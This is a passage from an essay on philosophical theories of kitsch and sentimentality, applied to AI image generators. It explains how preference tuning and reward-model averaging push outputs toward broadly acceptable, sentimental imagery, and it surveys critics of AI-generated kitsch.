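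Schmalzried defines kitsch as things whose dominant function is to let a large group of people enjoy their own emotions. Something is kitschy if it readily produces this kind of enjoyment. All kitsch is kitschy, but something can be kitschy without being kitsch. A Thomas Mann novel may contain passages that bring on an easy, agreeable sadness, while the rest of the book is too complicated for that to be its main function. Schmalzried would call such a novel kitschy art. She treats Jeff Koons's work in much the same way, because it has all the features of kitsch but gets viewers to stand back and think about their reaction, which prevents them from simply enjoying it.

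Her distinction also helps with sunsets. Kulka says that nature cannot be kitsch and that only pictures of it can. Ryynänen agrees in principle, but he describes feeling uneasy in the Norwegian mountains when the sun turned them pink and gold, because the view looked like a travel advertisement. Schmalzried can say that the sunset was kitschy but was not kitsch, because nobody made it. She also accounts for everyday objects better than Kulka does. Coffee mugs, sofa cushions and Christmas baubles are among the most typical examples of kitsch, and hardly anyone thinks of them as failed paintings. Her account also resolves the problem of the toddler's passport photograph, since its function is to get the child through border control.

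The drawback is that someone has to decide an object's dominant function. Schmalzried says this depends on what the object is best suited for or what people mainly use it for, and these can differ. In the 1990s the artists Vitaly Komar and Alexander Melamid worked with market researchers to ask people in ten countries, including 1,001 Americans, what they liked in a painting. Most wanted a blue and green landscape with water, some people and a few animals, and the artists painted a "Most Wanted" picture for each country. Ortlieb considers the paintings on their own prime examples of kitsch by Kulka's conditions, but he finds the project as a whole too ambiguous for that. By Schmalzried's distinction, the paintings could be kitschy while the project is a work of art about taste.

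A generated picture can change category in the same way. One person may print a sunset on a birthday card, and another may put the same image in an exhibition about birthday cards. Researchers who have only the image can therefore ask how kitschy it is, but they can't tell whether it is kitsch in Schmalzried's sense.

### Two ways of liking a picture

Ortlieb and Carbon, who are psychologists, turn Kulka's definition into something they could test. They treat each condition as a score between 0 and 1 and multiply:

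kitschiness = positive emotional charge × identifiability × conventionality

Multiplying the scores for Kulka's three conditions keeps his idea that each one is necessary. A picture that scores 0.9 on all three gets 0.73, while one that scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 gets 0.08.

They specify a positive charge because Kulka's condition, as worded, would admit snakes and spiders, which provoke strong feelings and are easy to recognise but make poor kitsch. The amendment is sensible, but a crying child is not a happy subject, so in that case the positive charge has to belong to the viewer's tender reaction.

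Kulka attributes the appeal of kitsch entirely to its subject matter, but Ortlieb and Carbon think that ease of processing also contributes. They cite many experiments in which people preferred things that were familiar, typical of their kind or sharply outlined. According to the theory of processing fluency, people enjoy processing something easily and attribute the pleasure to the object. Processing can be easy because people quickly see what a thing is or because they quickly fit it into what they already know, and both apply to kitsch.

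But ease cannot be the whole explanation. Ortlieb points out that traffic signs are standardised and very easy to recognise, yet people rarely feel affection for them. He therefore wants ease to amplify the subject's charm but not replace it, so he raises the emotional charge to the power of the two kinds of ease multiplied together. However, this formula makes appeal fall as ease rises, because a larger exponent gives a smaller result when all the values lie between 0 and 1. A subject with a charge of 0.5 has an appeal of 0.5 when ease is at its maximum, and of 0.93 when ease drops to 0.1. The idea may still be right, but it needs a different equation.

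Liking through elaboration, by contrast, takes effort and some knowledge of art, and the reward is a new way of seeing the subject. A viewer of Henry Moore's sculpture *Reclining Mother and Child*, for example, may not see a mother or a child until they read the title. Ortlieb and Carbon draw on a model by the psychologists Graf and Landwehr, in which a quick reaction of pleasure comes first and a slower judgement of interest may follow. Someone who wants to learn something from a picture can begin with "How cute!" and end with "How kitschy!" because they found nothing more in it. Greenberg made much the same distinction between enjoying a Repin and enjoying a Picasso.

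The evidence for this sequence is thin. Ortlieb and Carbon report that people reacted more favourably to kitschy household objects in an implicit association test, which infers attitudes indirectly, than when asked to rate them. This could mean that people warm to the objects at first and then have second thoughts, but it could equally mean that they go on liking them and are embarrassed to say so. Ortlieb has since developed a broader model, in which people turn to kitsch when they want security and to art when they want to explore, but he calls the findings so far inconclusive.

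### What can be measured in generated work

Researchers can assess the subject of a generated picture and its recognisability fairly directly by showing the picture to people who have not seen the prompt and asking what it depicts and how pleasant they find it. Ortlieb and Carbon suggest timing how quickly people name the subject and checking whether they agree on the name. They also suggest recording facial expressions, since people may hide a liking for kitsch. For a story, researchers might check how soon readers can say what it is about and how they are supposed to feel.

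Enrichment is much harder to measure. Ortlieb and Carbon replace it with conventionality and propose that naming speed and agreement could measure that too. But people can name Manet's barmaid as quickly as a barmaid on a beer mat, so naming speed can't distinguish the two. Comparing a picture with other outputs doesn't measure enrichment either, because a kitten in a diving helmet may look unlike every other picture in the set and still add nothing to anyone's idea of kittens.

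A generator makes Kulka's alteration test easier to run because it can supply dozens of slightly different versions of a picture. If raters chose between them more or less at random, most of the changes would be neutral. But the raters would be choosing the version that appeals to them, and Kulka denies that the appeal of kitsch is aesthetic.

His imaginary label may be more useful, since a generated picture already has one in its prompt. Researchers could ask one group to list what the prompt brings to mind and another to list what the picture brings to mind, then compare the lists to see what the picture added. Somebody would still have to decide which additions are substantial, because a hand with six fingers also gives people new associations. The answer would also depend on the viewers. A teenager who has never seen a Monet might get a good deal from an imitation that would bore a curator.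 And some enrichment would not appear on any list made in front of the picture. Researchers might detect it indirectly by checking whether people still like the picture after many viewings, but part of what Ackerman admired in Manet happens later, when someone who knows the painting is in a real bar.

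## Kitsch as false feeling, and the defence of sentimentality

Kulka thinks kitsch fails as art, but he doesn't accuse anyone of wrongdoing. Other critics consider kitsch dishonest and blame the people who make it, the people who cry over it, or both. Their opponents reply that crying over a kitten harms nobody and that the critics are uncomfortable with tender feelings.

### The charge of dishonesty

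The Austrian novelist Hermann Broch made the charge in its harshest form in a 1933 essay, quoted in Art and Popular Culture's *Hermann Broch*, where he called the maker of kitsch "a criminal who wills radical evil". In *Kitsch and Tendentious Art* (1955), Broch says that kitsch confuses ethics with aesthetics, because its maker tries to produce something beautiful when he should try to produce something good. Mandoki (2023), in *The Varieties of Kitsch*, quotes the same idea as two instructions, that artists must "work well" and makers of kitsch must "work beautifully".

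Broch objects to writers who rely on effects that are already "proven" and take their language from earlier books, never directly from the world. Such a novelist gives a dying man a faint smile and last words about the garden because he knows readers cry at them, instead of asking what this particular man would say to his wife. His prose may sound realistic, but it describes the world as people hope or fear it to be. A reward model also gives higher scores to effects that have already worked, because developers fit it to raters' past choices.

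Broch admits that no art can do without some effect, or without "a smattering of kitsch", and he thinks opera is built on effect. Kitsch therefore comes in degrees, so "radical evil" seems an odd name for it. His severity makes more sense alongside his metaphysics. McBride (2005), in *The Value of Kitsch*, explains that Broch located the source of artistic value outside aesthetics altogether. Broch also believed that ages of harmony give way to ages of disintegrating values, and McBride says Broch took an abundance of kitsch as the mark of decline. Someone who doubts these views can still accept his point about proven effects.

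The Czech writer Milan Kundera was more interested in the audience. In his novel *The Unbearable Lightness of Being* (1984), he describes two tears that flow in quick succession when someone sees children running on the grass. The first tear is for the children. The second is for how nice it is "to be moved, together with all mankind" by them, and in Kundera's view there is no kitsch without this second tear.

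For all mankind to share a feeling, the scene that prompts it must contain nothing that puts anyone off. *An Explanation of Kitsch* (2006), an essay from a graduate student's blog, quotes Kundera as saying that kitsch "excludes everything from its purview" that people find unacceptable in life. He called kitsch the aesthetic ideal of all political parties and movements. Electra's *Kitsch and Other Forms of Bad Taste* explains that when a single movement holds all the power, the result is what he called totalitarian kitsch. Under such a government, a citizen who fails to smile at the parade risks punishment. But Kundera did not think that anyone could live without kitsch. First Things' *Finding Kitsch's Inner Beauty* quotes his remark that it is "an integral part of the human condition".

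The British philosopher Roger Scruton extended Kundera's second tear to all sentimentality. In *The strangely enduring power of kitsch* (2014), he argues that sentimental people turn their attention from the thing that moves them to themselves being moved. For example, someone tenderly dressing a doll is touched by the thought of herself dressing it. Scruton concludes that kitsch is meant to deceive its consumers, who believe they feel a profound emotion when they feel "nothing at all".

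Scruton's claim that people feel "nothing at all" is hard to believe when they are crying. He explains it better in *Kitsch and the Modern Predicament*, a 1999 essay in City Journal. The essay concerns what he calls the higher emotions, such as grief, loyalty and self-sacrifice, which he thinks people can have only if they judge one another and accept being judged. His example is Albert Ketelbey's "In a Monastery Garden", a once famous piece of light music in which birds tweet while monks sing in the distance. Listeners are meant to feel religious peace, but Scruton says that such peace comes only through spiritual discipline and that a corny tune cannot supply it. Listeners may well feel something pleasant instead.

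### What is supposed to be false

Some critics would say that a man who cries at a film about a lost dog finding its way home has a false picture of the dog. The British philosopher Mary Midgley described sentimentality as misrepresenting the world in order to indulge our feelings. *Kitsch and Morality* (Alfailakawi, 2024) discusses her definition. According to another philosopher, Mark Jefferson, sentimental people misrepresent things as innocent. *Sentiment and Sentimentality* (Kieran, 2016) quotes his list of the qualities they dwell on, which includes sweetness, littleness and vulnerability. On this view, the man sees the dog as innocent and overlooks the fact that dogs bite.

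Scruton would object to the feeling. The man may take it for grief or a love of animals, but it soon passes and will never lead him to take any trouble for an animal. Oscar Wilde made the same complaint when he defined a sentimentalist as someone who wants "the luxury of an emotion without paying for it".

Kundera objects to the man's picture of himself. The man is crying partly because his tears show that he is kind and belongs with all the other kind people in the cinema.

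A viewer can make one of these mistakes without the others. A vet might know what dogs are like and be truly sad, yet still feel pleased with herself for being sad. Her neighbour might have foolish ideas about dogs but love them enough to spend his savings on their operations. Broch's accusation is against the maker of the film, who could have the wrong aim even if nobody in the audience was mistaken.

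### Solomon answers the charges

Robert Solomon, an American philosopher of the emotions, thought none of this showed that tender feeling is wrong. His *In Defense of Sentimentality* (1990) defines sentimentality as an "appeal to tender feelings" and traces the prejudice against it to a long-standing contempt for the passions in Western philosophy and literature. *On Kitsch and Sentimentality* (1991) addresses the charges against kitsch.

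Critics who say that sentimental people feel too much should be able to say how much would be right. Solomon thinks they avoid the question by using "sentimental" as if "too much" were part of its meaning. He accepts that tender feelings can be excessive or misdirected, but doesn't think this is a reason to object to tenderness as such. Strength alone doesn't make a feeling sentimental either. Kieran points out that the death of a child may justify overwhelming grief, while a wistful memory of a favourite café can be sentimental even when it is quite faint.

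Solomon accepts that kitsch manipulates emotion but denies that this matters. *The Problem of Kitsch*, an essay critical of him published in Confluence at New York University, reports his view that kitsch guarantees an instant and predictable response. But he says that manipulating an emotion only means causing it on purpose, which people constantly do to each other and which gallery visitors hope an artist will do to them. He suspects that they complain only when the emotion is affectionate.

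Most people mean more than that by manipulation. A friend who apologises gives you a reason to forgive him, whereas a friend who cries to avoid apologising does not. Still, it is hard to see how a mug with a kitten on it influences anyone without their noticing.

The charge of falsification fits Solomon's own example, a painting by the nineteenth-century French artist William-Adolphe Bouguereau. It shows two pretty, well-dressed little girls playing nicely, with no sulking or mess. Solomon replies that every emotion is selective. An angry person focuses on the insult and overlooks the other person's good points, and a loving person does the reverse. If leaving things out counts as falsifying, the painting is no worse than an angry newspaper column.

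Solomon also sees nothing wrong with enjoying an emotion. He thinks connoisseurs proud of their good taste may wallow in self-admiration more than admirers of kitsch wallow in sentiment. He points out that the charge of self-indulgence applies to the viewer, not the picture. Alfailakawi compares this to overeating, for which people seldom blame the cake. But a baker who had tested a thousand recipes to find the one customers couldn't stop eating might deserve some of the blame.

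Solomon concluded that the real objection to kitsch is "the rejection (or fear) of emotions", especially tender ones (quoted in First Things' *What's Wrong with Kitsch*). He also suspected snobbery and sexism, because the upper classes had long prided themselves on emotional control and men had used the same ideal to belittle women. Bourdieu's surveys lend some support to the claim about class.

But fear of tenderness does not explain all the critics' objections. The philosopher Karsten Harries also condemned "sour kitsch", in which people enjoy wallowing in despair, and Midgley thought that thrillers, too, distort reality and manipulate emotion. Some of the charges could be true even if every critic were a snob.

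### Feelings that don't fit the facts

The best reply to Solomon comes from his own theory, which he had defended for years, that emotions are judgements. *Poetics of Sentimentality* (Furtak, 2002) illustrates the theory with someone who is angry at John for stealing his car, and whose anger should vanish when he learns that the car never left the garage. If emotions are judgements, they can be mistaken, and that includes tender emotions.

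Furtak returned to the point in a review of Solomon's collected essays, reposted in *On the Ethics of Bad Art (Kitsch)* (2025). He noted that Solomon himself gives examples of emotions going wrong. It would be strange to grieve more for a goldfish than for a close friend, and a nature lover who thinks only of cute prairie dogs overlooks much of the violence in nature. Furtak argued that another philosopher would call these cases sentimental. Solomon admits that they are flawed, yet he treats critics' attempts to identify flawed emotions as a sign of prejudice.

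Furtak also answers the claim that every emotion is selective. A man in love may notice good qualities in a woman that other people have missed, so his partiality teaches him something about her. This differs from deciding what to feel and then inventing a pretext for it. One way to tell the two apart would be to change the facts. The lover will be shaken if he learns that the woman has been cruel to someone, but a man who only wanted a good cry can find another film. Schmalzried observes that the feelings kitsch evokes are loosely connected to their objects in this way, since a different object might produce the same emotion.

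This reply does not depend on disliking tenderness. Furtak applies it to patriotic kitsch, which can stir up hatred of an enemy. The reply applies less clearly to the kitten on the mug, because there is no actual kitten for anyone to be wrong about.

In her essay "Sweet Kitsch", which *An Explanation of Kitsch* summarises, the American philosopher Kathleen Higgins argues that a kitsch image appeals to viewers by referring beyond the picture to "a whole, complicated structure of beliefs" about how things are or ought to be. A kitten in a tree, for example, brings to mind the belief that small furry creatures are innocent. Viewers could therefore be mistaken about animals, childhood or home, even though the kitten is made up.

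Higgins partly supports both sides. She thinks that viewers supply the beliefs kitsch calls up, so no object is kitsch on its own and nobody could make a definite list of kitsch objects. That helps Solomon, because it is difficult to condemn a class with no fixed members. But she also says that kitsch provides "easy, effortless catharsis" and calls up large beliefs with no sign that anyone has thought about them. She compares this to feigned politeness.

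The *Confluence* essay accepts that sweetness is no more manipulative than anger, and makes the simpler objection that the trouble with kitsch is commercial calculation. This explains why people resent some greeting cards, but kitsch need not be made for profit. *An Explanation of Kitsch* mentions the romantic pictures that young people make for someone they fancy, which were never for sale but can look like kitsch years later.

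The same essay questions whether kitsch moves people at all. Its author stood in front of Bouguereau's *The Birth of Venus* and felt uncomfortable, as if he were loved by someone he wasn't attracted to. He concludes that philosophers can defend sentimental art while giving up on kitsch. But he also reports that prints of the painting sell in great numbers, at prices starting at 400 dollars, and presumably not all the buyers feel uncomfortable. His account explains why some people despise kitsch, but not why others like it.

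### Earning the feeling

Matthew Kieran, a British philosopher, agrees with Solomon's critics that Solomon's defence of sentimentality is too easy. The critics use "sentimentality" to mean tender feeling that has gone wrong, so pointing out that tender feeling is often fine does not answer them. Kieran accepts their definition and asks whether sentimentality in that sense is always bad.

One of Kieran's arguments is that comforting errors can be good for us. He cites a study in which 141 Dutch undergraduates compared their relationships with those of other students. On average they thought their own were better, and the happiest were the most convinced of it. Kieran suggests that such illusions may help people persevere with relationships. The study shows only that happiness is correlated with this belief, and some of the happy students may have been right. Kieran himself sees a more basic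 problem, which is that being useful doesn't make a belief true.

His better argument is that sentimentality often isn't a belief. Someone who buys flowers on Valentine's Day is expressing an attachment and trying to strengthen it, not estimating how his partner compares with other people's. Accuracy then seems the wrong standard for judging the gesture, as it would be for a hug.

Kieran's main example is William Wilberforce's 1789 speech in Parliament against the slave trade. A trader had claimed that the crews promoted song and dance on the ships. Wilberforce answered that sailors threatened chained captives with the lash to make them dance, and that the captives' songs were laments. He said one captain had threatened to flog a woman because her song was too painful for his feelings. He went through the death rates only after this. Kieran thinks Wilberforce needed to make his listeners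 care about the enslaved people before the figures could affect them.

The captain is an equally good example for the other side. He really was moved, and all he wanted was for the woman to stop upsetting him. His case shows how sentimentality might lead to brutality, as Midgley and Jefferson both argued it can.

Kieran separates Wilberforce from the captain, and good sentimental art from bad, by asking whether the feeling is earned. People earn it by what they have done and are prepared to do for the person or cause, and artists earn it by facing the difficulties. He compares two paintings by Norman Rockwell. In *Happy Birthday Miss Jones* (1956), schoolchildren surprise their teacher, and everyone is adorable. In *The Problem We All Live With* (1964), a small black girl in a brilliant white dress walks to a newly desegregated school between federal marshals, past a wall with a racial slur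 and the remains of a thrown tomato. Both paintings play on a child's innocence, but only the later one shows what threatens it.

Greenberg's theory had no room for this distinction. He used Rockwell's magazine covers as an example of what a peasant would like even better than Repin. The distinction is useful, but it justifies less kitsch than Solomon wanted to defend. Kieran has defended sentimentality by agreeing with Wilde that people ought to pay for it. He counts *Happy Birthday Miss Jones* among egregiously sentimental works, and a picture of a kitten on a mug shows even less difficulty than that painting.

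### When nobody is deceived

In *Emotions Guaranteed*, Thomas Küpper (2024) defends unearned feelings. He starts from an old comparison between an intellectual confronted with kitsch and a rich man who tells his butler to throw out a beggar because the beggar is breaking his heart. Küpper thinks the ordinary audience for kitsch is more like a host who has invited the beggar in, having decided beforehand which room he may enter and how long he can stay.

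He calls this arrangement the kitsch contract. The German romance novelist Hedwig Courths-Mahler described her books as "harmless fairy tales" that offered readers a "few carefree hours", and titles such as *The Beggar Princess* told them how the story would end. Readers agree to suspend their disbelief for a while and let the author steer their feelings, and in return she owes them the happy ending. They can give up control because they know they will get it back. Schmalzried makes a similar point about television, where Netflix openly advertises *Bridgerton* as "swoon-worthy, emotional, romantic".

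Küpper relies mainly on what authors and publishers promise, so he shows that they offer readers a contract but says less about how readers understand it. The idea also works better for romances than for advertisements or state parades, which people mostly see without choosing to. Still, it describes something familiar, since hardly anyone finishes *The Beggar Princess* believing that beggars usually marry princes.

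Kundera might not object to these readers, since Alfailakawi reads him as holding that kitsch stops being kitsch once people recognise it. Scruton's position is less clear. In 2014 he wrote of a deceived consumer, but in 1999 he had said that the pretence in kitsch must be "mutual, complicitous, knowing". Perhaps he thought that people half know. He says of Christmas that when everyone joins in, it is almost as though nobody were pretending. Botz-Bornstein's view in *Kitsch and Bullshit* (2016) explains more neatly how kitsch can be phoney without fooling anyone. He thinks that kitsch is more like bullshit than like a lie, because it plays with the line between the authentic and the false without consistently crossing it.

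A woman might watch the film about the lost dog every December, knowing that the dog gets home and that real dogs bite. She says she is having a good cry, and she doesn't call it grief or think it makes her a better person. On Solomon's and Küpper's views, no objection to her response remains.

Scruton could still complain that people who get used to easy feelings lose the ability to have demanding ones. Solomon believes the opposite, that tender feelings prepare people to act when someone needs them. This is partly a question of fact, and psychologists could check whether people who cry at such films are kinder the following week or feel that they have already done enough. Scruton and Solomon argue from examples, but both sides have them, as the captain and Wilberforce's listeners show.

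The rest of the disagreement is about value. People don't think less of a joke because it is easy to get and everyone laughs, so a critic has to explain why easy, widely shared tenderness is worse. The most likely explanation is that tenderness is supposed to be a response to somebody, and a person who is dying or in trouble deserves more than to give others a pleasant feeling. This is a convincing objection to sentimental deathbed scenes, but a much weaker one to pictures of kittens.

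The woman also chose her film, but someone who asks an image generator for a bleak picture of a funeral can get golden light and a single perfect tear without having chosen sentimentality.

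## What each view predicts when an average score is maximised

Preference tuning can lead a generator to add golden light to a funeral scene if raters, on average, like golden light slightly more than the alternatives, even if nobody at the company wants it there.

### From scores to outputs

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, write the aim of reinforcement learning, with its penalty for drifting from the starting model, as a single quantity to maximise:

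average score − β × KL divergence

The KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence measures the drift. It is the logarithm of how many times more likely tuning has made an output, averaged over the tuned generator's outputs. β sets the penalty on drift, so a small β means strong optimisation.

At the optimum, developers could gain nothing by moving a little probability from one output to another. Working through that condition gives, for each prompt,

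new probability = base probability × exp(score / β) / Z

The base probability is how likely the output was before preference tuning, and Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Direct preference optimization has the same optimum, because the score it assigns to an output is this formula solved for the score, apart from a constant.

When β is 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, an output that scores 0.1 higher than another becomes more than 10⁴³ times as likely, even if the two were equally likely before tuning. Outputs with equal scores keep the ratio of probabilities they had before tuning, whatever the value of β. So if a generator already makes one picture fifteen times as often as another that people like just as well, preference tuning won't correct the imbalance.

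### Three pictures of the sea

Suppose people ask for a picture of the sea, and the generator can make three: a beach at sunset, a storm in black ink, and an abstract in bands of grey. Forty per cent of raters like the storm best, then the sunset, then the abstract. Another 40 per cent like the abstract best, then the sunset, then the storm. The remaining 20 per cent like the sunset best and split evenly over the other two.

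Raters prefer the sunset to the storm by 60 to 40, because both its own admirers and the abstract's admirers choose it. They prefer it to the abstract by the same margin, and they split evenly between the storm and the abstract. The Bradley-Terry formula therefore puts the sunset's score ln 1.5, or about 0.41, above each of the others. If the three pictures were equally likely before tuning and β is 0.1, the sunset makes up about 97 per cent of outputs after tuning, although only 20 per cent of raters put it first.

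| β | Sunset | Storm and abstract, each | Effective number of distinct outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 29% | 2.9 |
| 0.5 | 53% | 24% | 2.8 |
| 0.1 | 97% | 1.7% | 1.2 |
| 0.05 | 99.9% | 0.03% | 1.0 |

The last column treats the three pictures as completely unlike one another. At β = 1 the generator makes the sunset one and a half times as often as the storm, which matches the raters' odds. Lowering β to 0.1 raises those odds to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1. Even if the untuned generator made the sunset only 2 per cent of the time and the other two pictures 49 per cent each, the sunset would make up 54 per cent of the outputs after tuning at β = 0.1.

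A hospital with room for one picture in its waiting room might reasonably choose the sunset, since nobody ranks it last. But a generator makes a new picture for each person, and four out of five people would nearly always get their second choice.

### What pooled choices leave out

The sunset wins because of how the choices are pooled. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) considers cases where the reward model's input leaves out something that affects raters' choices, such as who is choosing. It proves that scores fitted with the Bradley-Terry formula then rank outputs by Borda count, a voting rule. The proof assumes unlimited data and raters who see every pair equally often.

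On a ballot with three candidates, Borda count gives 2 points for a first place and 1 for a second. For every hundred raters, the sunset gets 120 points and the other two get 90 each. If raters had voted only for their favourite, the sunset would have come last, with 20 votes against 40 for each of the others.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also ran a simulation in which the alternatives were numbers from 0 to 1. Everyone valued an alternative below 0.8 at its own number. Above 0.8, half the raters valued it at twice its number and half at zero, so its average value was still its own number. The fitted scores closely followed Borda count instead of this average. Borda count ranks a divisive alternative at 0.9 about the same as an uncontroversial one at 0.4.

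But divisive outputs don't always lose. If 60 per cent of raters love the sunset, 40 per cent hate it, and opinion on the other two is evenly divided, the sunset again wins both comparisons by 60 to 40, so it gets the same score and the same 97 per cent of outputs. In the data, a bland picture that nobody minds looks the same as one that most people love and a large minority can't stand. The second is closer to what critics have meant by kitsch than the first, which is more like hotel art.

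Ignoring how strongly raters feel can also change which picture wins. Suppose each rater in the original three groups would give 10 marks to a favourite, 3 to a second choice and 2 to a last choice. The sunset would average 4.4 and its rivals 5.3 each. If second choices deserved 6 marks, the sunset would lead by 6.8 to 5.6. Raters would make the same choices between pairs in both cases, so those choices cannot show which picture gives more pleasure on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average pleasure from choices alone. The ranking does come out right when people's disagreements follow the same pattern for every output, but here raters disagree much more about the storm than about the sunset. The researchers add that giving less weight to strong feelings is sometimes wise, because catering to the most extreme raters could be dangerous.

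Averaging favours whatever raters can agree on, but predicting what that will be requires a theory of kitsch. The example assumed that everyone ranks the beach at sunset second, but the second choice could equally have been Hokusai's great wave. If raters also tend to prefer the more familiar of two equally good outputs, a tendency known as typicality bias, the beach at sunset has a further advantage.

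### When one picture does not take over

GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't regard this kind of sameness as a failure of training, because under common settings the optimum itself concentrates on one kind of output. Unlimited computing power and perfect optimisation would only bring the generator closer to that optimum. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly argues that maximising the expected score creates the pressure towards sameness, and that the penalty for drift only opposes it.

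*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the starting model gives every output some probability, the optimum does too, so the generator cannot collapse onto a single output. But its outputs can still vary very little. In the example, the storm still turns up about once in sixty pictures, but someone who asked for four pictures would see only sunsets about seven times out of eight.

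A large β prevents the takeover, but *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the generator then hardly improves on the score that developers wanted to raise.

Real training may not reach the result the formula predicts. *DiverseGRPO* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes training as a competition between groups of similar pictures. A group's share grows in proportion to its current size and its lead over the average score, so without a penalty the best-scoring group eventually makes up all the output, however small its lead. The penalty may not prevent this, because it acts only on pictures the generator still produces, as *Beyond the Dirac Delta* explains, so nothing brings storms back once they stop appearing in training.

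Developers can also change what they reward. *DiverseGRPO* adds a bonus for pictures that belong to a small group of similar ones. If a prompt produced one picture of a storm and fifteen of sunsets, the storm would get a bonus of 4 and each sunset about 1, before any weighting. GX-Chen and colleagues instead adjust the scores so that every output above a chosen threshold becomes equally likely. If all three sea pictures passed, each would make up a third of the outputs. But a picture that only a minority likes could fall below the threshold.

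Another option is to let the score depend on who is asking. People who love storms would then get storms, and nobody would have to accept a compromise. But storm lovers might still get the easiest and most flattering storms, because the generator would be maximising their approval just as hard.

Finally, the formula applies to each prompt separately. If someone asks for a storm and raters have judged how well each picture fits the request, the storm should score highest and the sunset should almost never appear. But an aesthetic predictor doesn't use the prompt, so developers who tune on its scores push every request towards the same looks. *Universal Aesthetic Alignment* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers commonly optimise image generators for a broad, average notion of appeal, and that this can work against people who deliberately ask for something abstract, uncomfortable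 or rough.

### Writers who have called generated work kitsch

Several writers have called generated pictures kitsch, though they don't all mean the same pictures. Varnelis's early 2024 essay *California Forever or, the Aesthetics of AI images* comes closest to the argument about averages. It starts from publicity images for a proposed city in California, which showed American flags and children on old-fashioned bicycles. The city's backers eventually admitted using an image generator.

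Varnelis partly blames the users, whom he compares to amateur photographers with expensive cameras and no training in art. He also blames the use of an aesthetic predictor, trained on people's ratings out of 10, to choose pictures for Stable Diffusion. He calls this "the return of Komar and Melamid, as robots", after the artists who used surveys to find out what the public wanted and then painted it.

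His best evidence is the glow he sees in so many generated images. The writer Andy Baio examined 12 million of the selected pictures and found that the most frequent artist was Thomas Kinkade, who sold luminous paintings of cottages through galleries in shopping malls. This is suggestive, but Baio looked only at pictures that had passed the filter. Almost 6 per cent of them came from one site that sells prints and posters, so Kinkade may just be very common online. To show that the predictor gave his work an advantage, someone would have to count the rejected pictures too. The filter also operates before preference tuning, so in the formula it would raise the base probability of a glowing cottage, and tuning would then multiply whatever advantage the cottage already had.

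Grba (2026), in *Bizarre Love Triangle*, assumes that hobbyists produce kitsch with generators and asks why respected artists do too. He finds five faults in their work. Some artists keep the generator's recognisable look, and others try to avoid it and fail. Their criticism of AI is often weak, they rely on human-like figures where abstraction would work better, and they repeat earlier artworks without acknowledging them. One of his examples is Jason Allen's *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won a digital art prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. Grba considers it a smooth blend of nineteenth-century styles with little thought behind it.

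Grba also mentions Komar and Melamid when discussing a series by Aurèce Vettier. Vettier trained a generator on personal photographs and films, prompted it with a hundred descriptions of dreams, and used the results as templates for oil paintings. Grba criticises the paintings for "unwittingly defaulting to statistical averages". However, an average over one artist's photographs is different from an average over many raters' tastes, so if these paintings are kitsch, preference scores may have little to do with it. Grba puts more of the blame on artists, prize juries and the AI industry's patronage.

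Davis (2026), in *On AI Kitsch*, discusses plainly bad pictures, such as a world map with "AFRICA" written over Ireland. Davis defines kitsch as bad art that people enjoy ironically or because it confirms a comforting view of the world, in this case that AI and the people who sell it are good. For example, the organisers of a 2023 conference on AI and ethics at Carnegie Mellon University hung sloppy paintings by a robot in expensive gilt frames. This is Kundera's complaint applied to a new party line. The complaint doesn't depend on preference scores, and tuning might even reduce this sort of kitsch, since raters presumably dislike mislabelled maps.

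In *The Aesthetics of AI Art*, the philosopher Alice Helliwell (2025) proposes that weirdness is central to generated art, in contrast to the view that such art is typically sweet or familiar. She treats weirdness as a way of violating norms, and a picture that violates norms is hard to fit into Kulka's definition. She and Varnelis could both be right, because a generator can produce a glowing cottage with an impossible staircase. But if raters mark down impossible staircases, a generator trained on their ratings will, over time, produce the cottage without the weirdness.

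### Whether a generator should share people's taste

Researchers use "alignment" to mean making AI systems act in accordance with human values, usually moral ones. In *Aesthetic Value and the AI Alignment Problem*, Helliwell (2024) argues that the problem includes aesthetic values too, and that people should not want full alignment with them. She supports the philosopher Martin Peterson's moderate position that AI should align with some human values but not all. In *The Art of Misalignment*, an interview on the AITEC Philosophy Podcast, she says that mismatched taste is less serious than a threat to human life. She also accepts that someone using an image generator may want it to produce what they find valuable.

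Her argument is most convincing for a future system that could create something good that people hadn't yet learned to appreciate. It is less clear what today's developers should do about it. Raising β makes a generator follow raters' taste less closely, but only by keeping it closer to the pictures it learned from, which might be stock photographs.

Emanuele Arielli (2024), in *Made by and for humans?*, objects more specifically to averages. He thinks a generator risks producing "artificial kitsch" if it relies on average judgements, such as that a sunset is more beautiful than a dustbin or a crisp photograph better than a shaky one. People may disagree about whether a picture is beautiful or kitsch, partly because they use taste to set themselves apart from others. He concludes that a model has no single correct answer to learn. To recognise bad taste, a model would have to take account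 of whose taste it was.

Arielli says users start from idyllic landscapes and magazine-cover faces and need enough "escape velocity" to get away from them. This suggests that people with a definite idea and the patience to revise their prompts will notice less kitsch than people who accept the first result. He also thinks standardised beauty pleases at first and becomes dull later. He doesn't expect personalised scores to solve the problem, because people who see only what suits them could end up in aesthetic echo chambers. Helliwell would presumably also object that a generator perfectly matched to one person's taste can never improve that taste.

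### Predictions that could turn out wrong

The formula implies that strong tuning makes outputs for the same prompt more alike, whatever raters like. If they preferred etchings of factory chimneys, the generator would produce those. Style homogenization alone is therefore not evidence for any theory of kitsch. Each theory has to predict what the outputs will converge on, and researchers can check this by comparing a generator's outputs for the same prompts before and after preference tuning.

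Someone who types "kitten" has met Kulka's first condition without any help from the developers. A vague prompt, such as "a picture for my wall", reveals more about what tuning favours because it leaves the subject to the generator. A request for something grim is a good test of the charge of falsehood, because if the result is cheerful, the user didn't ask for that.

Solomon's defence is harder to test, since he could accept that tuning makes pictures more tender and ask what is wrong with that. Küpper's idea of a kitsch contract is easier to challenge. It would not cover a user who asked for something else, and it would be a weak defence if people regularly felt cheated afterwards.

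| View | What strong tuning should do | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Greenberg: kitsch supplies art's effects ready-made | Viewers take in the outputs faster. Style varies more than subject and mood. | Viewers need as long as before, or subject and mood vary as much as style. |
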